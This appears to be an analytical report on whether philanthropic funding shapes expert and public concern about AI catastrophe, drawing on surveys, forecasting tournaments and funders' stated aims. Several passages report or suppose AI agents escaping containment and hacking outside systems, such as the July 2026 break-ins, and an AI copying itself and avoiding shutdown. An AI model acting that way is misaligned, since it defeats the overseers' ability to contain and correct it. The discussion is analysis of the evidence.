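| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry tended to think that others exaggerate the danger, but still thought researchers should be concerned about it. The figures for safety researchers are much less reliable. Judging from the published percentages, only about eight took part, and most came from ERA, so they may not be typical of the field.

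Field also measured how well respondents knew the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gain power, because both would help it reach the goal. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Another idea is scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

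Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if worried people read more about what worries them. Imagine two fields of 1,000 researchers each:

- In the first, 200 people are worried. A random 200 of the 1,000 read the safety literature, and it raises the number of worried readers from 40 to 80.
- In the second, 240 people are worried from the start, and reading changes nobody's mind. A third of the worried read the literature, but only about a sixth of the others do.

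A survey would give the same result in both fields, with 80 of the 200 readers worried and 160 of the 800 non-readers. In the first field the arguments persuaded people, while in the second they attracted people who already agreed. The AI Impacts survey, like any survey taken at a single moment, can't be used to distinguish these explanations. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little, and Grace and colleagues say either explanation could be right.

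A proper test has to assign the reading at random, which Field did. Each participant read one of four short texts: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the differences between texts were too small to separate from chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading a short text also gives little evidence of what months in a training programme might do.

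Field suggests that sceptics dismiss the danger of AI because they have not read about it. A sceptic could reply that the most concerned people fear AI because they understand less about how it works. In Field's survey, those people knew slightly less about standard machine-learning methods than the others did. The data do not strongly support either claim.

### Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Narayanan

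Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. They are a fairer test of expert opinion than a list of people known for worrying about AI, because the judges chose them for their research rather than their opinions about risk. Two of them, Hinton and Bengio, now warn that AI could cause human extinction.

Hinton's career did not depend on EA-aligned donors. He spent decades at the University of Toronto, and from 2013 he also worked for Google. In the spring of 2023 he said he had changed his mind about how soon AI might surpass people, largely because of what the newest language models could do. He left Google that May so he could speak freely, and has since put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. His case rules out the strongest version of the charge, that only people funded by these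 donors believe in the danger. Funded researchers had worked on the arguments for years, so their ideas may have reached him, but he had no grant to gain by accepting them.

Bengio's case is less clear because he has received philanthropic money for safety work. He also became publicly alarmed in 2023, when he signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI, with early support from Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. That money came two years after his change of view and cannot have caused it. But Open Philanthropy had also granted $2.4 million for safety research in Montreal in 2017, of which $1.6 million was for Bengio and his colleagues. Critics could point to that grant, but it came almost six years before his public alarm, whereas ChatGPT appeared only a few months before. The timing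 suggests that progress in AI mattered more, and that the donors later backed someone who already agreed with them.

LeCun had the same evidence and came to the opposite conclusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01%, next to a scenario in which people will not build unfriendly AI. Facebook, now Meta, hired him in 2013, and he led its AI research for years before leaving at the end of 2025 to start his own AI company. The estimate below 1% that Field attributes to him dates from 2023, ten years after he joined, so by the standard used for Bengio, the money came before the opinion. This does not show that Meta changed his mind, because a company that wants to build advanced AI would naturally hire someone who thinks it is safe, just as worried donors back worried researchers.

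Some people with a stake in AI companies do not play down the danger. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned chances of catastrophe ranging from roughly 10% to 25%, while continuing to build the technology. They might gain if investors think their products are that powerful, so their estimates are not free of self-interest either.

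Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor wrote that "the whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities), because no past data exist to check such estimates against. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote the remark in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) and object that waiting for strong evidence can lead governments to neglect real dangers. Whoever is right, a survey of probabilities cannot record Narayanan's view accurately. Recording him as 0% would be wrong, and leaving him out makes the remaining experts look more worried than the profession is.

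Princeton pays Narayanan's salary, so he does not depend on AI companies or donors worried about AI for his living. Academics' research funding is often less independent than their salaries. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one, though this is not evidence about Narayanan himself. They also note that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

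If company money lowered estimates of risk, researchers in industry should give lower ones than academics. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both groups, though O'Donovan and colleagues found that people in industry were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. The comparison is imperfect because many academics have also received company money, but it gives no sign of a large effect on estimates of extinction risk. The AI Impacts survey also found no rise in the median while donors were spending more, so critics of the industry and critics of the donors both have little evidence about the wider profession.

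### Public opinion

The British public is more pessimistic about AI than AI researchers are. In a 2023 British government survey, 28% of people thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of researchers in the London survey. More than a third of the public expected AI to have no positive effect on people's lives, a view shared by under 1% of researchers. But both groups picked the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

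In the September 2026 Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. One person might use "moderate risk" for a 2% chance and another for a 40% chance, so the poll cannot show whether the public is more worried than the median researcher, whose estimate was 5%.

The 63% is weak evidence, whether critics cite it to show that donors have frightened the country or safety campaigners cite it to show that ordinary people, who receive no grants, see the danger too. A real danger or a successful scare campaign could produce a high number, because most people cannot examine an AI system themselves and rely on news, films and social media. Donors pay for some of the reporting on AI, but the summer's security incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation had also been in the news shortly before the poll.

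Experience with AI isn't consistently linked to more or less concern either. In a July 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 American voters, the third who said they had tried AI were generally less concerned than the rest. AI researchers, who know the technology far better, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it, according to Grace and colleagues. Polls are more useful for judging the Statement on Superintelligence's other requirement, strong public buy-in, because it depends on public opinion, whether or not the public is well informed.

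## How worried and sceptical forecasters have performed, and whether they change their minds

Surveys record what experts believe, but not how well they predict. In the best public test, experts predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately than a comparison group of skilled forecasters who feared AI less, though both groups expected too little progress. If donors had filled the field with people prone to alarm, the experts should instead have expected AI to advance faster and do more harm than it has. Nobody can yet score their estimates of the risk of extinction.

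### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events up to two years ahead. Coefficient Giving, the institute's main funder, did not pay for the tournament.

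Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both with a team. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers paid for arguments that persuaded other participants, accurate forecasts of nearer events, and accurate guesses about what other participants would say, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023).

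The table gives median estimates for 2100. The estimates for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), and those for AI come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Catastrophe means the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

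| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Few people on either side changed their minds, despite months of discussion and prizes for persuasion.

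The experts are only a rough stand-in for the funded groups. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI himself, didn't notice anyone with substantial machine-learning expertise among the experts he dealt with. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually worried.

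People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A general sense that the world is fragile would explain this, and so would a shared culture, since some donors to AI risk work also fund work on pandemics.

### Who was closer on AI progress

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four questions about AI.

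| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts had expected AI to win a gold medal at the Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. The superforecasters had also expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4 had already exceeded that by 2023, if the leaked figure of $63 million that Astral Codex Ten cites is right.

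The experts' lead is easy to overstate. On MMLU, they gave the actual outcome 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result favours them by 3.5 to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to one, but that assumes the results are independent, and all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single result, the ratio is closer to three to one.

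Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

The climate questions suggest that the AI experts may have beaten the superforecasters partly because specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, and AI happened to advance quickly. Climate experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Climate experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The machines removed 0.01 million.

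Forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk, which is the most important result for the charge of capture. The most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others. Someone could predict AI systems' exam scores perfectly and still misjudge what goals a powerful AI would have, whether people would notice a problem in time, or how hard it would be to kill everyone.

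*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives critics more support. Participants who argued most strongly that AI was dangerous made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants would be. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for confirming evidence when no result will soon prove them wrong. It also fits a minority who are right, because the disaster they fear lies mostly in the distant future. Neither explanation shows that funding made anyone's forecasts extreme.

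### The newer expert panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In one question, they rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means the most important technology in a decade, 8 in a century and 9 in a millennium. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap more than halved.

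The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. Their median date for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours is 2028, while the experts' is 2030. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. In the same survey, they predicted that AI would reach that success rate on tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. By 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had already measured a model at three hours and six minutes.

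Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The panel has different members from the 2022 tournament, so these figures can't show whether experts have become less worried.

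Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that a single event caused by AI would result in at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the experts gave 62%. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction may therefore still expect it to do serious harm.

### Eight weeks of argument

One explanation for the 2022 stalemate was that participants had too many questions and too little time to absorb each other's arguments about AI. The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

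It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them, and others came through the wider effective altruism community.

Participants debated on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarise the other's views. They then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be mostly settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

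Rosenberg and colleagues report these estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4%–55% |

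Most of these small changes in the estimates had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six clearly cited a better understanding of the evidence, specifically evidence on how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

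If each side had given the other's judgement as much weight as its own, both could have ended up at about 2%, the geometric mean of 0.1% and 25% when expressed as odds. Neither side's estimate came close to that figure.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain their failure to agree. Doubt that powerful AI will arrive does not explain it either, because both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450. When the institute asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the groups' median forecasts were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

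The two groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

### What the small movement implies

The worried participants could change their minds. One lowered their forecast from 60% to 30% in two months, partly because of changes in public attitudes, which someone determined to be alarmed could have dismissed. Good news seems to have changed the group's views more than the sceptics' arguments did. This matters for a ban because an expert who responds to events but not to arguments might still approve a system after convincing safety tests.

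The sceptics were just as hard to persuade, and most came from outside the effective altruism community, so philanthropic money is not needed to explain why people stick to their estimates. The project also selected people who disagreed strongly, who were probably harder to move than typical experts. In other fields, participants in such projects also rarely switch sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

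Good forecasters spent 80 hours on the case for AI risk and remained unmoved, which counts against the case. Sceptics sometimes conclude that it must be weak, but superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years, and they were slower than the experts in the tournament to foresee AI's progress.

For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of new evidence, though some may defer to colleagues. Either way, members of a close-knit field are likely to change their minds together or not at all.

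### The questions that could change their minds

The questions most likely to change the worried group's minds were whether major powers would go to war and how much progress would be made in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence that would reassure one group would often not change the other's views.

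One of the best questions for bringing sceptical and worried participants closer together was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between typical members of the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The expected effect is small partly because the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the sceptics gave it about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which would still be far below the worried group's estimate.

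### What the 2026 break-ins confirm

The incidents of July 2026, including the hacking of Hugging Face, come closer to this crux than any earlier event. The worried side had warned that capable agents might escape human control, and the sceptics had asked for a real demonstration of danger. The break-ins confirm that agents can get out of environments meant to contain them and attack outside systems, so anyone who had dismissed that as science fiction was wrong.

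These incidents do not settle the crux, which also requires an AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. An agent that hacks a website as a shortcut to finishing an assigned task is dangerous, but it is weaker evidence for the extinction argument than an agent that hacks to gain lasting power. The incidents also do not show whether a more capable system could keep going after people tried to stop it.

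The break-ins also fit part of the sceptics' account. Some members of the newer panel expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The pauses in testing and the AI Kill Switch Act that followed the break-ins are early examples. The sceptics will have been right about how society reacts if these responses lead to effective safeguards, but the worried side will have a better case if they fade.

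Even people who agree on the strength of this evidence could end up further apart in percentage points. Suppose the break-ins were three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that was not. A sceptic who had put the risk at 0.12% should then move to about 0.36%, and a worried participant at 20% should move to about 43%. Both would have reasoned correctly, though the wider gap might look like a sign that neither had listened. The institute could find out whether the 22 participants changed their minds by asking them for new estimates. When it went back to a few tournament forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their earlier estimates.

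### Predictions that failed or remain open

The worried side has made mistakes in the direction of alarm, and some of its best-known forecasts remain unsettled:

- In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built a model of when AI would transform the world, based partly on the price of computing and how much companies would spend on it. By 2023 her price forecasts were already wrong, though closer than the superforecasters', and her spending forecast for 2025 was far above what any company was then known to have spent on one model. Her median date for transformative AI, which she moved from 2050 to 2040 in 2022, is still in the future.
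- The tournament's strongest believers in AI risk thought other participants would give higher long-range estimates than they did.
- Some worried participants in the 2023 project had expected governments and the public to take less notice of AI than they did. One then thought it somewhat likely that the United States and the European Union would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. President Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order makes that correction look too optimistic, at least about America.
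- The tournament's experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave 1%.

This record contains errors in both directions, so it does not show a consistent bias towards alarm. But a fair score would need every dated prediction by the funded groups, including the forgotten ones, and nobody has collected them all.

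The most important predictions are almost impossible to score. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts put it at 3%. If humanity survives, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only about 1.03, because they gave survival a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%. Even against a forecast of 20%, survival would favour a forecast of 0.12% by a factor of only about 1.25.

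### How far to trust the institute

Coefficient Giving has a known opinion about AI risk and pays for most of the Forecasting Research Institute's work, so the institute's results need more scrutiny than those of a disinterested body. The ties were especially close in the 2023 project. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the funder's staff helped choose the worried participants and recommended what the sceptics should read beforehand, including essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. Page Hedley, whose non-profit supported the July 2026 open letter from AI company employees, helped analyse the data and edit the report.

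The scoring of the tournament is well protected against bias. Participants made their forecasts in 2022, before anyone knew the answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute had no control over how well AI would do at the Mathematical Olympiad. In the later project, half the participants were sceptics, and they could suggest changes to how the institute interpreted their disagreements. The institute published its code and the participants' forecasts in its *adversarial-collab* repository, so critics can redo the analysis. When an outside reader found that the institute had misdescribed a question in the newer panel, it revised the report, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

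The institute has also published results that its main funder might not welcome, including the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk and the lack of any link between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were. It would have had reason to leave these results out if it wanted to make the worried side look good.

These safeguards do less to prevent bias in the choice of people and questions. A funder's staff may recommend the worried researchers they find most persuasive, who may not be typical of the field. All four AI outcomes in the table above measure what AI can do, which is where worried experts have done best, and none measures whether AI harmed anyone. If sceptics had written the questions, they might have asked in 2022 how many people AI would kill by 2025, or how often an AI would resist being switched off. The worried experts might have done well on those questions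 too, but the published scores don't cover them.

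## Whether the funders and their grantees want a permanent ban

Judging by what they publish and fund, hardly any of the funders want to rule out superintelligence permanently, but some would accept a very long wait. A person can think superintelligence very dangerous and still want someone to build it one day. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if companies build it this decade, and at 1% if they wait until scientists understand it far better, and so support a long ban but not a permanent one. Even the critics mostly complain about delay rather than a permanent ban. Wang, for instance, alleged a campaign for a "government-mandated AI development slowdown".

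### Stated aims

The AI Futures Project in the table below is a research group that forecasts AI progress, and Stop AI is a small protest group.

| Stated aim | Who holds it | When superintelligence could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Build advanced AI and protect society from its harms | OpenAI Foundation (2026) | No condition stated |
| No single position | Coefficient Giving (March 2026) | Depends on the grantee |
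| Slow AI down and add controls | Jaan Tallinn (listed November 2026) | If the controls and veto committees allow it |
| Pause now | AI Futures Project (December 2026) | Slowly, under a treaty or if talks with China fail |
| Ban until conditions are met | Future of Life Institute (October 2025) | After scientific consensus and public support |
| Ban until conditions are met | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (November 2025) | After a great advance in understanding |
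| Ban for good | Stop AI | Never |

None of the eight largest funders in Manifund's November bulletin has a permanent ban among its listed aims. In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, the biggest of the eight, Berger described "a diversified approach to AI giving" without a "single theory of change for how to make AI go well". Coefficient's largest recent AI grants, to Resolution and Redwood Research, pay for technical work on making advanced AI safe. That work would be much less useful under a permanent ban, but a donor who wanted a ban might still fund it in case the ban failed.

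Tallinn wants more restrictions than Coefficient does. Besides speed limits, veto committees and off-switches, his priorities include certification of data centres and labelling rules. But veto committees and off-switches are only useful if somebody is developing or running AI, and he also wants to encourage some uses of it, such as healthcare. He has promised $5 million, plus up to $5 million more if others contribute twice as much as he adds, for a prize to get leading AI companies to inspect one another's security before they deploy new models. It would be odd to fund this if he expected to stop those companies altogether.

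The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, has hardened its demands. In 2023 it asked for a six-month pause, and in 2025 its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition with no end date. Between the two, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, published an essay, *Keep the Future Human*, which proposed to "close the gates to AGI and superintelligence" and build more limited tools instead. The statement allows for the prohibition to be lifted, but some people at the institute would probably be content to keep it in place for a long time.

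The institute's largest donor seems to want something milder. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. (Weiss-Blatt's figure of nearly 90% for Elon Musk's share of the institute's funds cannot include this gift.) In a January 2025 essay, Buterin suggested preparing to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. The institute has not simply adopted his view, though his money may still have influenced its position.

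Among established grantees, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute comes closest to wanting a permanent ban. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that a moratorium on large training runs should be "indefinite and worldwide". An indefinite moratorium can still end, though, and in November 2025 the institute's researchers published a draft treaty to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence. They would let development resume after a great advance in understanding, which could take decades, since Yudkowsky thinks today's methods are nowhere near good enough. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $7.7 million in 2020, when the institute was mainly doing technical research, so that grant was not for campaigning.

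The AI Futures Project's plan could end a pause even if AI was still unsafe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, was replying to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had just called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks the world needs many years of slowdown, but if the talks failed, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing the race to China.

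### Money for pause campaigns

An organisation that wanted a permanent ban might ask for a temporary one because more people would support it, but its grants would be harder to disguise. If the largest funders secretly wanted to stop AI, they would have good reason to fund the groups that openly campaign to stop it.

PauseAI is the obvious candidate for a group that wants a permanent ban. Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, began organising it online in 2023, and according to Shaastra it has grown into a grassroots movement with chapters in 15 countries. But Holly Elmore, the founder of its American counterpart, PauseAI US, has complained that EA institutions would not fund pause advocates. UnHerd also contrasts protesters with the rest of the AI safety movement, which it says has traditionally taken an "insider approach" and worked with AI companies, research centres and think tanks.

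Elmore has an interest in the matter, and a funder can turn down a group without opposing its cause. Gaensbauer, a commenter on the EA Forum, wrote that many people there doubted how effective groups like PauseAI were, but that effective altruists had badly underestimated the public. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, wrote in October 2023 that the world would pause if it were up to him, though he was less sure about a partial pause. He could have supported a pause in principle and still thought a campaign for one would backfire. The donors' stakes in Anthropic and their ties to its staff are another possible reason for turning such groups down, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered most.

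Whatever the reason, the refusals are hard to reconcile with a plan for a permanent ban. They are also evidence against the weaker claim that the big funders pay for whatever makes AI look most frightening. But some effective altruists who favour faster development report a strong backlash from the rest of the movement, so its members may be more eager to slow AI than its grants suggest.

More money may now be reaching campaigners through Lightcone Commons, since two of its evaluators, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, want a halt. As of 1 November, Lightcone had not published a list of its grants, so it is too early to say whether the grants fund campaigns that Coefficient would have turned down.

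The Survival and Flourishing Fund has become more careful about campaigning. The company that runs it says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work likely to inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, said in September 2026 that some applications had not advanced even though the fund's evaluators recommended them. The company also asked nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The nine include the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. Their opinions are not binding, but a funder determined to get a ban by any means would have little reason to ask for them.

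Cathy Rogers, a research consultant who studies protest movements, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the climate movement benefits from its mixture of tactics because its members share an overall goal. AI safety donors fund a similar mixture, but they have not agreed whether the goal is to build superintelligence safely, build it later or never build it.

### The best-known signatories

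The Statement on Superintelligence would be suspect if most of its prominent supporters had taken the donors' money. The best known include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

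Two of the twelve, Bengio and Russell, have large, documented research grants from EA-aligned donors. Bengio's came both before and after he became publicly alarmed. Russell's research centre at Berkeley received about $17 million from Open Philanthropy in two grants, in 2016 and 2021. He had already warned about superintelligent machines in a 2014 article with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek, so the grants cannot explain why he began to worry. No comparable grant to any of the other ten appears to be public.

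Two in twelve is little reassurance, because most of the twelve would have no say in a scientific consensus. Only Hinton, Bengio and Russell are AI scientists, and two of those three have had grants. With so few people, the true proportion of prominent AI scientists who signed and have had grants could be anything from about 10% to nearly all of them. The check would also miss private gifts, speaking fees and donations to a signatory's charity. A better check would take a random sample of the AI researchers who signed, look for their names and laboratories in the funders' grant lists, and do the same for researchers who did not sign.

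### The hope for a future shaped by AI

Williams and Hendrycks make the opposite criticism, that effective altruists are too willing to hand the future to AI. Hendrycks explains the reasoning behind this criticism in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Many people in the movement lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most happiness minus suffering, no matter whose it is. If AIs could be much happier and far more numerous than people, this view could favour giving them nearly all the world's resources.

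Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers a compromise in which AIs would get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He also cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. Critch sits on the board of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so at least one person close to the donors has publicised the problem. Tom Davidson, who left Open Philanthropy in 2025, has written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover".

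These examples are weaker evidence about donors than about a set of ideas. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, and he writes about company employees rather than funders. Critch's 10% is his own estimate for the whole industry. Davidson was comparing AI control with rule by a single human, not with democracy. On the EA Forum, one commenter replied to *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* that the movement worries about human extinction "almost obsessively". Another pointed out that someone who wants a universe of happy AIs must first solve alignment, because an AI with arbitrary goals would not pursue anyone's happiness.

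Hendrycks also writes as an insider. Open Philanthropy paid for most of the early work of his Center for AI Safety, and SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023) lists Tallinn on the center's board. His attack on the movement suggests that people can accept its money and still criticise it harshly, at least once they are well established.

William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, gives Williams and Hendrycks some support. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he proposed that the movement adopt "the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well". *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a complaint from inside the movement, says that for its most prominent organisations this has become "functionally all that matters". People with that mission expect the transition to happen, and a permanent ban would prevent it. Such a ban might count as an existential catastrophe by the usual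 longtermist definition, since it could deprive humanity of most of its potential.

But the same philosophy implies that very long delays can be worthwhile. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If a good future would last a billion years, 1% of it is 10 million. By the same arithmetic, a century's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in 10 million, and for almost everyone alive today, a delay that long would be the same as a permanent ban.

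Someone who cares only about people now alive would be less willing to wait. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the population. If we generously assume that a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. For a longtermist who counts the one-billion-year future, a cut of one in a billion would be enough. Few effective altruists apply the calculation so literally, and a long ban has dangers of its own, including secret development. Still, Williams and Hendrycks weaken only the claim that the movement wants a permanent ban, because a strict longtermist could reject a permanent ban on principle and keep asking for another decade's delay.

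### An organisation that outlives its danger

Organisations can also want a danger to last for reasons unrelated to philosophy. The classic example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity founded in 1938 to fight polio and famous for its March of Dimes appeals. It funded Jonas Salk's vaccine research and the huge field trial of 1954. The vaccine worked, and annual cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to under 6,000 in 1957. In 1958 the charity, which still had its staff, local chapters and volunteers, took on a new mission that included birth defects.

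The charity paid for a vaccine, announced that it worked and then looked for something else to do, which critics think an AI safety group could never do. But the historian David Oshinsky argued in *Polio: An American Story* (2005) that polio was never as widespread as the publicity suggested, and that accidents and cancer killed many more children. The case therefore supports the suspicion that a charity will exaggerate a danger to raise money, but not the suspicion that it will refuse to admit the danger is over.

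Polio, however, was easier to declare beaten than the risk of extinction from AI would be, because doctors could count polio cases and no similar count exists for extinction risk. An AI safety group's staff could sincerely keep finding reasons to worry for many years, and they would have no financial reason to stop looking.

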